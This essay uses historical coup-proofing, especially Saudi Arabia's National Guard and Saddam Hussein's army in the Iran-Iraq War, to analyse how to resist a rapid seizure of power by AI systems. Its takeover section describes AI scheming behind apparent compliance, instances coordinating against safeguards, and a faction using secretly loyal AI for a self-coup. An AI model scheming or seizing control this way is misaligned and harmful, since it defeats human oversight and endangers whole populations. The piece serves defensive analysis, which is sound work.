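# Coup-proofing as a model for resisting a rapid seizure of control by AI systems

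## What coup-proofing is and how it stops a coup

Coup-proofing is a ruler's effort to make a coup less likely to happen or less likely to succeed. A ruler who fears his officers may create a second army to counter the first, split the regular forces among rival commanders, rotate officers before they build a following, or fill the key regiments with his relatives. These measures are all meant to prevent a small group inside the state from quickly seizing control of it.

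If artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to do much of the work of ministries and armies, those systems, or a few people they obey, could quickly take control of a state. Whether coup-proofing measures would slow such an attempt depends on how they work against soldiers.

### What counts as a coup

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the serving chief executive. This excludes the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979, which was a foreign invasion. It also excludes a revolt of Nepalese police over their food rations, which was a mutiny because nobody challenged the prime minister. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, which governments have reasons to invent, and 52 self-coups, in which a leader already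 in office seized powers beyond the constitution. The omission of self-coups matters here because a head of government with obedient AI systems could attempt one.

Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days, so the Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. They concede that the one-week threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but researchers can at least check whether an attempt meets it. They still use the rule. When they provisionally added an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026 to their running list, they allowed up to a week before coding the outcome.

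Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, count 839 country-years with at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2021. Plotters succeeded in 376 of them, or nearly half. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that this rate mostly reflects the odds plotters will accept, rather than how weak the regimes were, because plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution. If he is right, a measure that makes coups harder could reduce the number of attempts without changing the success rate.

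### Why a few battalions are enough

In February 1936, a group of Japanese lieutenants and captains occupied large parts of central Tokyo with a little over a thousand soldiers. Undecided officers considered joining them for some hours (Orbach 2017, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). An army can crush a force of that size if it chooses to fight, but it often doesn't because of the position of the officers outside the plot.

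The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied how officers choose sides in a coup, using 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and some 300 hours of interviews with participants. An officer who learns of a coup may lose his career or his life if he picks the wrong side, and he also wants to avoid a firefight with men of his own army. So he tends to join the side he expects to win, whatever he thinks of the government. The side that most officers join wins, so he has to guess what the others will do while they guess what he will do. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what the others do. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts Singh's view with two older ones, that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger force wins, or like an election, which the more popular side wins.

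Baker and colleagues formalize this idea in a model where a coup succeeds if the share of potential participants who join is at least as large as the regime's strength. A regime with strength below zero falls whatever anyone does, one with strength above one survives even if everyone rebels, and between those values the outcome depends on how many join. Suppose each participant gains *g* from a successful coup and loses 1 in a failed one. If everybody has almost exact information about the regime's strength, everybody joins when that strength is at or below *g*/(1 + *g*), and nobody joins when it is above. When the gain equals the loss, this threshold is one half. When the gain is three times the loss, the threshold rises to three quarters, and a regime that only a large majority could bring down now falls because each participant expects the majority to join. The sharp switch from nobody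 joining to everybody joining is an artefact of the assumption about information, and Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that gave this kind of prediction only limited support. Still, the formula separates two things a ruler can try to change, the strength of the regime and what people stand to gain or lose by joining.

Plotters try to convince the rest of the army that the coup has already succeeded. They seize the ruler if they can, then the main radio and television stations, and announce that the matter is over. The Kellogg Institute quotes Singh as putting the message this way: "We've already won." A broadcast works well because every officer hears it at once and knows that the others have heard it too. In 2019, the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó used Twitter to call on soldiers to rise. In an interview that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t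 Good for Coups* (2019), Singh explained that a unit commander who saw the message could not tell how many of his colleagues had seen it, and that following Guaidó's account would have marked him as a traitor. Guaidó also had only low-ranking soldiers behind him. Singh told an interviewer for GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed* that generals at Guaidó's side would have made a very different impression. In the wider data, too, coups by senior officers succeed more often than coups by junior ones.

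Turkey's failed 2016 coup is a difficult case for the theory. The plotters seized a major television station and announced their victory on air, but they still lost. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that a single broadcast no longer decides a coup in a country with many channels. Singh answers, in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, that plotters must also shut down the stations they are not using. This reconciles the theory with the Turkish case, but it makes the plotters' task much harder than it was in 1960.

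Other objections concern loyalty. The Tokyo rising collapsed after the emperor, whom the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put it down. Orbach takes this as evidence against Singh's claim that ideology hardly matters. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, points to an attempt in Ghana in 1967 that ended when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters. The emperor's order partly fits the coordination account, since every officer knew that the others would obey it. But it worked because of a shared belief about who had the right to command, and plotters cannot create such a belief overnight. So although the coordination account explains why small forces can win, capturing a transmitter does not guarantee success.

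### The measures, and the step each one blocks

A coup has roughly four steps: the plotters recruit accomplices, prepare in secret, move troops to a few places, and win over the remaining units or persuade them to stand aside. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-Proofing and Civil War*, uses the term coup-proofing only for measures that reduce the army's ability to carry out a coup. A broader definition, which is more convenient here, also includes measures that make the army less willing to attempt one.

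*Recruitment by kinship or sect* hinders the first step. The ruler gives sensitive posts to people who would lose out if the regime fell, so a plotter has few potential accomplices among the officers whose commands would be useful in a coup. Saddam Hussein, for example, drew heavily on Iraq's Sunni Arab minority for his security services.

*Pay* works on the same step by making loyalty worth more. But Sudduth stresses that the money and equipment that please an army also make it better at coups. Officers used to a large budget may also stage a coup before the ruler can make a cut they suspect is coming.

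*Officer rotation* makes a coup harder to prepare. A colonel who has spent only eight months with a regiment does not know which of its captains would follow him, and they have little reason to trust him. The loss of those ties also makes the regiment less effective in battle.

*Overlapping security agencies* make a plot more likely to be detected. When several agencies watch the army's officers, and perhaps each other, a plotter has to deceive or recruit more than one of them. Each added accomplice is also someone an agency may already be following. Rulers use what the agencies find to purge the disloyal before they can act.

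*Duplicate command and reporting channels* add a second line between a military unit and the ruler or his staff, bypassing the unit's commander. If a general falsely reports that his tanks are on exercise, he can expect someone else to report where they are. If orders must also be confirmed through the second line, he cannot move the tanks on his word alone.

*Fragmented command* hinders a coup once the troops move. The ruler divides the army into rival forces and limits communication and joint training between them. No officer then controls enough troops to seize all the necessary places, and officers who might join forces have seldom worked together.

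*Counterweight forces* give a ruler more protection in the last step of a coup than any other measure. A counterweight is a force able to oppose another that tries to seize control, and counterbalancing means keeping such forces outside the regular army's chain of command. Presidential guards, armed police and militias can all serve, and Saudi Arabia's second army has been a standard example since James Quinlivan's 1999 study. *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, Emily VanMeter's review in The Strategy Bridge of a book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin, explains two difficulties that a counterweight creates for plotters. First, its officers rarely meet army officers, so contact between them looks suspicious. Second, its officers have reason to doubt the plotters' promises, because a new regime would see an armed force with ties to the old ruler as a danger and might well disband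 it. De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts and found that fear of what would follow a coup, and the resistance this fear produced, played a part much more often than the difficulty of making contact. In data from many countries, counterweights are associated with fewer successful coups, though not with fewer attempts.

In Singh's coordination game, a counterweight places armed men in the capital who do not gain by joining whichever side the others join. If they start shooting, or just broadcast that they are holding out, the plotters' claim that the coup has already succeeded stops being credible, and officers who were about to join have a reason to wait.

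### The guardianship dilemma

Coup-proofing also makes an army worse at fighting wars, because a coup and a war require largely the same abilities. Political scientists call the underlying problem the guardianship dilemma, meaning that a force strong enough to protect a ruler can also overthrow him. On the usual view, a ruler with dangerous enemies must either build a strong army and accept a higher risk of a coup, or keep the army weak and risk defeat.

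*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that this reasoning overlooks the enemies a general inherits when he overthrows the ruler. He gains nothing by seizing power if he then loses the country to them.

Their model has a ruler and one general. The general's fighting power, *F*, is his competence multiplied by the resources that the ruler gives him. The ruler's own guard has power 1, so a coup succeeds with probability *F*/(*F* + 1). An outside threat of size *T* then arrives, and a general still in place defeats it with probability *F*/(*F* + *T*). If he survives, he enjoys a benefit *b*, between 0 and 1, under the old ruler, or 1 if he has taken power himself. An attempted coup costs him *c* in any event. Comparing the two payoffs shows that he stays loyal when

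*T* ≥ (*F*/*c*) × [*F*/(*F* + 1) − *b* − *c*].

As an invented example, suppose *F* is 4, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1. A coup would succeed four times in five, yet the general stays loyal if the outside threat is 16 or more, because he would probably not survive to benefit from the coup. At a threat of 4 he rebels. Effective coup-proofing might double the cost of a coup, *c*, to 0.2, and a threat of 6 would then be enough to keep him loyal. A serious outside threat therefore lets the ruler spend more on the army with less fear of a coup, provided both sides know the size of the threat. In the model, no coup occurs when the threat is common knowledge. The ruler chooses the most capable general available and, where necessary, gives him fewer resources than the war requires.

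Coups do happen, though, and McMahon and Slantchev attribute them to generals usually knowing more about the enemy than rulers do. A ruler who overestimates the danger gives the general an army strong enough to overthrow her, and the general, who knows that the danger is small, does so. A ruler who underestimates the danger has a loyal army that is too weak to meet it. Better intelligence for the ruler weakens this dilemma.

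McMahon and Slantchev's model leaves out most of what Singh describes. It has one general and no hesitating colonels, and they say they are not explaining how coups are organised. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* makes a more damaging point, that an army can betray a ruler without a coup by declining to fight for him. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it may have little reason to risk itself against a popular rising. On Paine's account, only a radical movement that threatens the whole elite makes such an army reliably loyal. This seems the better guide to a guard's behaviour, which depends less on the size of the threat than on what the guard expects to happen to it if the other side wins. De Bruin found the same for counterweights.

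### Four questions to ask of any counterweight

Whether a counterweight would stop a particular attempt depends on whether it has its own command, the means to resist and a reason to resist, and whether it learns of the attempt in time.

A palace guard that takes orders from the general staff cannot be relied on to stop a coup, because a plotter on the staff can order it back to barracks. The guard needs the means to resist, though these need not match the whole army's. In Ghana in 1967, a few officers and an arrest were enough to stop a coup, but a guard with only rifles cannot hold a ministry against tanks for long. The guard also needs a reason to resist, which is easy to overlook because an organisation chart doesn't show which units would fight and which would wait.

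Singh estimates that coups happen in hours. In that time, a counterweight must find out what is happening and make its resistance known, or undecided units will assume that no one is resisting. Singh thought Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, looked weak in 2019 because he took twelve hours to appear on television, longer than Erdoğan had taken.

### Two forms of an AI takeover

Applied to AI, the problem takes two forms.

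In one scenario, AI systems seize control for themselves. The typical worry is scheming, in which a system appears to comply while covertly pursuing aims its operators would reject. Favouring relatives and raising salaries would not work on an AI system, and rotation between posts does little if the next post holds another instance (running copy) of the same model. Officers have to guess whether others will join a coup, but instances may not face this problem if each can predict what the others will do. Structural measures, such as separate command, divided access and a second channel for reports, are more likely to carry over. Even these could suffer a common-mode failure, in which several safeguards fail at once from one shared cause.

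In the other form, a few people seize control using AI systems that obey them. They might have lawful authority over the systems, or they might have given the systems a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Most coups are won or lost when the plotters try to persuade thousands of officers that victory is certain. These plotters could skip that step if AI systems did the officers' work and carried out orders without waiting to see who wins.

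A counterweight's reasons to resist also depend on whether the coup is led by an AI system acting for itself or by a human faction. Human soldiers and officials who face an AI system acting for itself are close to Paine's case of a threat to the entire elite, and they may have little to gain from bargaining. A human faction can offer them posts and pardons, as coup plotters have long done.

The two forms can call for conflicting safeguards. Strict obedience to a small chain of human command is a natural defence against AI systems with aims of their own, but a president planning a self-coup would want the same obedience. An AI system that refuses unlawful orders would obstruct the president, but its operators would depend on its judgement of what is unlawful, and a scheming system could use that discretion to pursue its own aims.

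## Saudi Arabia's second army

Saudi Arabia has two armies under separate ministries. The regular army defends the borders. The Saudi Arabian National Guard, which grew out of the tribal fighters who helped found the kingdom, protects the ruling family, including from the regular army. For about half a century, rival princes ran the two forces. In 2017 one prince gained control of both without merging them.

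### Five policies in three countries

In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) tried to explain why the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria had become so hard to overthrow from within. Plotters attempted fifty-five coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Asad, who seized power there in November 1970, was still president when Quinlivan wrote.

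Quinlivan found the same five policies in all three countries. The rulers gave the posts that matter most in a coup to people tied to them by family, tribe or sect. They built an armed force parallel to the regular one, and they ran several security agencies that watched the army and each other. They also gave regular officers good technical training. Finally, they funded all this, which oil made easier for Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

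Quinlivan argues that training officers can discourage coups, even though better officers should be better at carrying them out. A well-trained officer, he says, works out how much force he would need to defeat the parallel army and adds a margin. He then has to approach more unit commanders, and each approach can give him away. If one commander in ten would inform on him, to use an invented figure, he has a 73 percent chance of approaching three without betrayal but only a 35 percent chance of approaching ten. This argument assumes that the officer plans for a battle. A plotter who expects most units to join whichever side seems to be winning, as Singh describes, would attempt a coup with fewer commanders.

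In Quinlivan's account, the parallel force has to be able to engage disloyal units close to the palace and the ministries, and perhaps defeat them there. It needs a line to the ruler that bypasses the defence ministry, and enough confidence to face regular troops. It should also have the same kind of weapons as the army, so that any officer planning a coup has to take it into account. It need not be as large as the army or able to beat it in a civil war, since it only has to keep the outcome in doubt so that other officers wait.

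Syria came close to this situation in 1984. Asad had fallen ill and suspected that his brother Rifaat meant to succeed him. Rifaat commanded the Defence Companies, a parallel force of four brigades and the largest body of troops in Damascus. On the night of February 26, two other parallel forces loyal to the president deployed in the capital, and the two sides faced each other for about a month. Meanwhile, sheikhs from one branch of the Alawites, the religious minority to which the Asads belonged, reportedly told their followers to leave the Defence Companies. Rifaat gave way after a meeting with his brother. Asad had faced the guardianship dilemma, because the force he created to protect himself from coups had become a threat to him. He survived because he had other parallel forces.

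All three regimes in the study had survived, and Quinlivan did not compare them with similar regimes that fell. His cases are therefore better evidence of how the measures fit together than of how much each contributed. The Arab uprisings of 2011 suggest that some measures matter more than others. According to Lutterbeck (2021), in *Coup-proofing in the Middle Eastern and North African (MENA) Region*, armies with ties of kinship or sect to the ruler suppressed the protests, as in Syria. In Tunisia and Egypt, where rulers had relied on material benefits or on counterbalancing, the armies held back and the rulers fell. An uprising differs from a coup, but a ruler who sets up a second force cannot take its loyalty for granted.

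### How the family built the Guard

The Saudi royal family could supply commanders for a second army but could not fill its ranks. Quinlivan put the family at 0.2 percent of the population. He also calculated that a community needs more than 70,000 members to provide 10,000 soldiers, even if every man in his twenties and thirties serves. So the Guard recruited from tribes in and around Najd, the central region. These tribes had stood by Ibn Saud, the kingdom's founder, when some of his religious warriors revolted in 1929. The regular army recruited heavily from the Hejaz, a western region that Ibn Saud had conquered.

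According to Teitelbaum's *A Family Affair* (2003), Ibn Saud's son and successor, King Saud, formed the modern Guard in May 1955. The king seems to have done so partly because about a hundred army officers had plotted to set up a military government on the Egyptian model. The historian Sarah Yizraeli, whose work Teitelbaum draws on, thinks those officers were angrier about a pay cut and the growth of the rival force. If she is right, the counterweight helped provoke the plot, which then became a reason to enlarge the counterweight.

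The Guard also began passing oil money to the tribes. Teitelbaum cites American estimates that up to a million Saudis depended on the Guard for income, medical care or schooling. A new regime led by army officers would have had little reason to keep paying. Guardsmen therefore had reason to fear what would happen to them after a coup, and De Bruin found that this fear was the most common motive for resisting one.

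Al Harbi, a colonel in the Guard, wrote in *Saudi Arabia National Guard (SANG)* (1991) that its commander reported directly to the king and had his own budget. The Guard also had its own training centres, supply base and military academy, which graduated more than 500 officers a year. So an army officer who wanted accomplices in the Guard would have met few of its officers in his normal career.

In the mid-1970s the Guard had 26,000 men and the army 36,000, and the Guard's light infantry had hardly any staff able to direct more than one battalion at a time. The United States had agreed in March 1973 to help modernise the force, and under that and later agreements it undertook to equip four mechanised infantry battalions and one artillery battalion. Smith (1975), in *Saudi Arabian National Guard Modernization Through U.S. Army Project Management*, describes a plan to give each mechanised battalion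 about 1,000 men, 96 armoured cars and 143 tactical radios. In 1991, Al Harbi described brigades of about 5,000 men with their own heavy artillery.

The government also kept the two forces geographically separate. After a defence survey in 1974, it decided to station the regular army in new military cities near the borders and the main invasion routes. Under a separate plan, the Guard was stationed at Hufuf, near the oil installations, and at Jeddah, Riyadh and Ha'il. Quinlivan notes that the last three garrisons put Guard units between the army and the capital. The separation was incomplete, since the army was also concentrated between Riyadh and Dhahran, according to Teitelbaum.

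Teitelbaum, relying on the military analyst Anthony Cordesman, reports that Saudi Arabia's two armies had separate communications systems, no joint war plans and no joint exercises. Their officers held one token liaison meeting a month. To fight together, each force would have had to send the other an officer carrying a radio. Cordesman could see no military justification for this. Teitelbaum thinks the royal family wanted the forces kept apart because that made it harder for them to join in a coup.

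### What a plotter in the army would have faced

To seize Riyadh in the 1990s, an army commander at Tabuk, in the far north-west, would have had to recruit other commanders without alerting the security services, then move his brigade hundreds of kilometres with no explanation that others could verify. He could not have ordered the National Guard back to its barracks, because it did not take orders from the defence ministry. He would have had few contacts among its officers and little to offer them. If he had reached Riyadh anyway, he would have found armed men there who expected to lose if he succeeded.

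It is less clear whether those men could have held him off. The Guard had armoured cars but no tanks, and very little air defence. Teitelbaum concludes that the regular army's tanks and aircraft could easily have defeated it. He suggests that the family may have thought a coup unlikely by then, or that rival princes wanted to keep the Guard weak. Brookings' *Saudi Arabia's Quiet Transition*, written in 2013, calls the Guard the strongest military force in the country. The two judgements are a decade apart, and heavy spending on the Guard may explain part of the difference. But by Quinlivan's standard, the Guard did not need to win an open battle. Holding a few streets for a day might have been enough if the rest of the army was still undecided.

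The second army would have been little use against aircraft. In 1969 the authorities uncovered a plot involving several hundred officers, who reportedly planned to bomb the royal palace and proclaim a republic, and stopped them before they could act. The government grounded the air force, and when flights resumed, the aircraft carried no munitions. Quinlivan also mentions limits on fuel for training flights, which kept pilots from flying far.

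The Guard's separate radios prevented a plotter in the army from using them to send false orders, but the separation also meant that the Guard could not learn from the army's network that a brigade had left its base. Either force could move without the other knowing, so the Guard depended on other people to warn it.

This arrangement was expensive, and it left the kingdom weak against foreign enemies. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Saudi forces could not have defended their own country, so the king called in American troops. Few rulers have an ally powerful enough to compensate for an army divided this thoroughly.

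### Agencies that watched the forces and each other

The security agencies were responsible for warning of a coup. The Saudi interior ministry ran the ordinary police, a secret police force called the Mubahith, a counterterrorist unit and a frontier force. It also ran a lesser-known force, descended from Ibn Saud's original fighters, that protected banks and other important sites. The Guard had its own internal security role, which it gave to its more lightly armed infantry and tribal levies. The religious police worked independently of both the ministry and the Guard.

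Quinlivan compares overlapping security agencies to a market with several sellers of security and one buyer. If a ruler has only one agency, it can fail him by doing nothing, or it can turn on him. Iraq's sole security chief nearly succeeded in a coup in 1973, and the regime then created more agencies. When several agencies have overlapping duties, an agency that hides a plot has to worry that another will report it, and one that works hard can expect a reward. Quinlivan lists nine bodies in Syria with security or intelligence functions, including air force intelligence, which operated well beyond the air force.

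Overlapping security agencies help only if their reports reach the ruler by separate routes. Asad mostly telephoned his subordinates himself, but three or four security chiefs had the right to call him, so no single agency controlled what he heard.

By 2002, Prince Sultan ran Saudi Arabia's defence ministry, and his half-brother Abdullah commanded the National Guard. Sultan's full brother Nayef controlled the interior forces, and Nawwaf, who was close to Abdullah, ran the intelligence service. Full brothers generally trusted each other more than half-brothers, so the four bodies were closer to two camps than to four independent checks. But neither camp could take over the state without facing armed men commanded by the other.

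The Guard, which protected the family from the army, had already helped one member of the family depose another. In March 1964, King Saud rejected a ruling by the religious scholars that left him only the title of king, and he placed his own Royal Guard around his palace. Crown Prince Faysal had the National Guard surround the palace. The Royal Guard refused to withdraw, so officers loyal to Faysal arrested its commander, who was one of Saud's sons. Saud abdicated that November.

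### One prince takes control

Abdullah commanded the Guard from 1962 until 2010. After Fahd became king in 1982, he tried to take the Guard away from Abdullah, who was by then crown prince and refused to give it up. Abdullah later became king, passed the Guard to his son Miteb, and made it a ministry in 2013.

King Salman succeeded Abdullah in 2015 and made his son, Mohammed bin Salman, defence minister. In June 2017, Mohammed bin Salman replaced Mohammed bin Nayef as crown prince, and bin Nayef also lost his post as interior minister. *Saudi Defense and Security Reform* (Partrick, 2018) reports that bin Nayef's nephew took over the interior ministry, but that the Mubahith and three special forces branches went to a new body, the Presidency of State Security, which answered directly to the king.

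On Saturday, November 4, a royal decree dismissed Miteb as head of the Guard and appointed Khaled bin Ayyaf in his place, according to Egypt Today's *KSA appoints new ministers for economy and national guard* (2017). Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia detains princes, ex-ministers after cabinet reshuffle* reported that Miteb was detained within hours. An anti-corruption committee under the crown prince had been created earlier the same day. Separate branches of the royal family had long headed the security institutions, but the crown prince now controlled them directly or through people who owed their posts to him and his father, the king.

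The Guard had its own armoured brigades, yet a written order was enough to remove its commander, Miteb. Legally, his position was no weaker than Abdullah's in 1982, since the king was supreme commander both times. But Abdullah was next in line to the throne. Miteb's father was dead, and two of his brothers had lost their posts as governors in 2015, as Asia Times noted, which left him as the last of his branch in a key position. The Guard's independence had depended on the standing of the prince who led it, and a separate budget and radio network could not replace that.

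Partrick (2019), in *Saudi Arabia's Elusive Defense Reform*, found that the Guard's senior officers had kept their posts and that its ministry remained separate. The new minister was a minor royal, respected in the force as a former battalion commander, and unlikely to resist if the crown prince reduced its autonomy. The Guard was still outside the planned joint command, but its large purchases now depended in effect on the royal court. Partrick thought that the Guard's lack of tanks made its old role as the regime's protector implausible, and that the new state security body was becoming the crown prince's own guard.

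Army officers plotting a coup would still face much of the old obstacle. An army general still has no authority over the Guard, and guardsmen still have pay and privileges to lose. Partrick thinks the separation of the two forces is useful to the crown prince, who also has reason not to provoke the tribes behind the Guard.

The Guard offers much less protection against the crown prince, or against anyone who gains control of his office. Before 2017, a prince who wanted to seize the state faced at least one rival with troops of his own. Now one man can give orders to the army, the Guard and the security police through separate channels, just as one AI model could serve ministries that have separate chains of command. The new state security body gives Saudi Arabia one more security organisation than it had before 2017. Its agents can still warn of a plot in the barracks, but if they learned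 of a plot by the crown prince, they would have to report it to his father or, once he inherits the throne, to him.

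## Iraq under Saddam Hussein and the cost of coup-proofing in war

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Saudi Arabia could call on American troops to make up for its divided forces. Iraq had already fought Iran for eight years with an army that Saddam Hussein had kept from becoming too capable. He lifted several of his restrictions for part of the army before that war ended, so the war offers unusually good evidence of how much they had weakened the army.

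Saddam Hussein had reason to fear his officers. Iraqi soldiers carried out seven coups between 1936 and 1941, one in 1958 and two in 1963. Saddam's Baath Party took power in July 1968 with the help of three disaffected officers, then pushed its military allies aside within two weeks. One of his generals later recalled him comparing the army to a pet tiger.

In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Talmadge attributes the uneven performance of authoritarian armies to how they promote officers, train, organise command and handle information. Her earlier doctoral thesis, *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), traces these practices through the Iran-Iraq War, partly from tapes and papers captured from Saddam's government. She judges an army by whether its units hold together under fire, whether its soldiers use their weapons and terrain well, and whether different kinds of unit can fight together.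 She does not judge it by whether it wins, since a good army can lose to a much larger one.

### The restrictions and the skills they destroyed

The Baath leadership purged the officer corps after 1968 and filled it with party members, increasingly men from Saddam's home town of Tikrit. After he became president in 1979, Saddam promoted some lieutenant colonels to major general and gave them divisions, although they had never held the commands in between. A plotter would have found few sympathisers among the officers who commanded troops. But these new division commanders had to coordinate several brigades without ever having led one, so the army lost much of its ability to plan and run large operations. In a taped meeting in 1980, a division commander told Saddam that a capable officer had missed promotion only because he was not a party member. Saddam approved the promotion after a long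 discussion of whether the man could be trusted.

Saddam also moved officers frequently between commands. This kept them from building a personal following but made their units less cohesive in battle. One officer told Saddam during the war that the practice should stop, but it continued for several more years. Randomly assigning AI models to tasks would imitate this rotation.

Limits on training kept units from becoming dangerous in the capital. A tank brigade that can move quickly and fight its way into a foreign city can do the same in Baghdad. Few Iraqi officers trained abroad with their new Soviet weapons, because Saddam feared they would come home with communist ideas. These limits left the army with poor gunnery and tank crews who could not manoeuvre. Saddam admitted to his generals in the mid-1980s that the army should have trained before the war, yet a commander was still pleading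 with him in March 1987 for a month or six weeks of training per battalion.

Officers in different units had little contact because they feared that a conversation might look like a plot. Saddam also discouraged cooperation between the army and the air force so that the two could not plan a coup together, which made it hard for generals to arrange air cover against Iran. In 1984, Iranian troops built a 17-kilometre pontoon bridge through the Howizeh Marshes, and no Iraqi aircraft tried to stop them.

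Saddam backed up these limits with duplicate channels of command and reporting. The Republican Guard, then a small force protecting the regime in Baghdad, answered to him alone. The Popular Army, the Baath Party's militia, had its own chain of command outside the defence ministry. Political officers sat in the regular units and reported to Saddam, and an intelligence officer listened in on corps commanders' conversations. A commander planning a coup therefore had to deceive people who did not work for him. But commanders became afraid to act without approval from headquarters or the political officer, so the army lost speed and initiative. They also hid their losses, because reporting a failure could lead to execution. According to Talmadge, senior officers said they often got information faster from the news media than from their own commanders at the front.

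Iraqi engineers, by contrast, were good at bridging rivers, and supplies generally reached the troops. Talmadge suggests that Saddam may have allowed these skills because they would be of little use in a coup. If poverty or culture had been the main cause of the army's failings, engineering and supply should have suffered too.

The two parallel forces differed greatly as counterweights. The Popular Army had about 250,000 members in 1980, more than the regular army, and its party leaders had reason to resist a military coup. But its recruits usually trained for about two months, mostly with small arms, so it could have done little more than delay tanks. The Guard was much smaller and better trained, and it recruited heavily from Tikrit. Saddam needed it in Baghdad, which affected how he used it in the war.

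### Khorramshahr, 1980

Iraq invaded Iran on September 22, 1980, with about 2,750 tanks against some 500 that Iran could operate. Most Iranian combat units had only 30 to 50 percent of their authorised men because the new revolutionary government had purged the army. Within days, Iraqi forces reached Khorramshahr, a town of 70,000 people near the southern end of the border. About 3,000 Iranian regular soldiers and several thousand Revolutionary Guards, the new government's own force, defended it with little more than rifles, grenades and petrol bombs.

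The Iraqis first shelled the town heavily, which angered its inhabitants and filled the streets with obstacles to tanks. The Iraqis soon learned that tanks could not enter without infantry. But the infantry had never trained for urban fighting, and it advanced so cautiously, even through weakly defended districts, that the Iranians repeatedly ambushed it. Neither the tank crews nor the infantry scouted ahead vigorously, and both tended to wait for heavy guns to clear the way.

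The army then used an armoured division to seal off Khorramshahr while a special forces brigade and the Republican Guard brigade took a hurried course in street fighting. These two brigades captured the town on October 24. Iraq had suffered some 8,000 casualties and lost 100 tanks and other armoured vehicles, while an estimated 7,000 Iranians had been killed or wounded. The Guard brigade soon returned to Baghdad. Quinlivan adds that even while the brigade was being committed to the battle, a unit with the Guard's original task of protecting the regime went back to the capital.

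The delay also gave Iran time to reinforce Abadan, a larger nearby city that Iraq never fully captured. On December 7, Saddam announced that Iraq would fight only defensively.

Street fighting is hard for any army, and the plan was partly to blame for the failure. A former Iraqi general recalled that the troops did not know how to reach their objectives or who would support them. But the Iraqis also fought badly in open country, where small numbers of Iranian tanks regularly beat larger Iraqi units because their crews manoeuvred and shot more accurately. Those crews belonged to the old regular army, which American instructors had trained under the Shah. Both armies had suffered purges, so Talmadge attributes the difference largely to training.

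### Two defeats in 1986

Iran recovered most of its territory by mid-1982 and then invaded Iraq. Saddam made modest changes, such as promoting some officers who had fought well, but the war settled into a stalemate. Two defeats in 1986 persuaded him to make larger ones.

On the night of February 10, Iranian troops crossed the Shatt al-Arab waterway in a rainstorm and landed on the Faw peninsula, Iraq's only access to the Gulf. A Popular Army division held the peninsula, with about 1,000 reservists in the town of Faw. Most of the militia fled within two days. Commanders were slow to report the losses, and the leadership in Baghdad kept expecting the main attack elsewhere. The reporting system Saddam had built could alert him to a plot in the barracks, but it was slow to report an invasion. When officers are afraid to report bad news, a ruler's warning of a coup may also be delayed.

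Even the Republican Guard failed to retake the peninsula. In one week, Iraqi tanks wore out 200 main gun barrels. The air force later flew as many as 200 sorties a day, and Iraq also used chemical weapons. After about a month of failed counterattacks, Iraq had contained the Iranians but not removed them.

In May, Saddam sent four divisions to capture Mehran, a lightly defended Iranian border town that he hoped to exchange for Faw. The corps commander wanted to take the heights above it. Saddam refused, apparently because this would have required elite troops he wanted near Baghdad. The Iranians took the heights and attacked the Iraqis below. The Iraqi commander asked for air support, but his request had to go through Baghdad, and the Iranians had driven his troops from the town by the time approval came. Saddam recalled him and is believed to have had him executed.

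Mehran is the war's clearest case of coup-proofing causing a defeat. The elite troops were absent because they were protecting Saddam, and the aircraft were late because he did not allow the army and air force to deal with each other directly.

### The retrained Guard and the second battle of Faw

After the defeats, Saddam's generals demanded more freedom. In meetings in July 1986 and March 1987, they persuaded him that Iraq could not win by defending fixed lines, and that he could not run a weeks-long offensive from the palace. Saddam now gave Guard commands to officers who had proved themselves in battle and removed incompetent friends and relatives. He stopped the constant rotation, withdrew many political officers and let field commanders make more decisions. He also let the army and air force communicate directly.

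The Republican Guard grew from seven brigades in 1986, by Quinlivan's count, to at least 25 by the end of the war with Iran. Saddam took it out of the front line and had it retrained at every level from squad to corps. Its units rehearsed attacks on full-size copies of Iranian positions, and one general recalled firing ranges that ran 24 hours a day. The training was so hard that many officers no longer wanted to serve in the Guard, so Saddam offered better pay and benefits.

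In April 1988, the Guard used this training on the Faw peninsula, where it had failed two years earlier. It led the attack that recaptured the peninsula in less than two days. This time, tanks, infantry and artillery followed a plan they had practised together. Iraq won four more quick offensives between May and July, and in August Iran accepted a ceasefire on much the same terms it had refused in 1982.

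The two battles of Faw make an unusually strong comparison because the country, the ruler and the terrain were the same. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) argues that the Iraqi army improved between them because Saddam had come to see Iran as a greater danger to his rule than his own officers. The improvement did not come from leaving the army alone, since Saddam remained closely involved in military affairs.

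But more than the restrictions had changed by 1988. The Guard had taken the best men from the rest of the army, and some 50,000 Iranians had died in the failed attempt to take Basra between December 1986 and April 1987. At Faw, the Iraqis heavily outnumbered the garrison and attacked it with nerve gas. Talmadge herself notes the view of Kenneth Pollack, a historian of Arab armies, that Iraqi exercises and the operations that followed were heavily scripted. A rehearsed attack on known positions requires less initiative than a battle that takes an unexpected turn. The changes to the restrictions probably made the victories possible, but it is hard to know how much they added to the margin.

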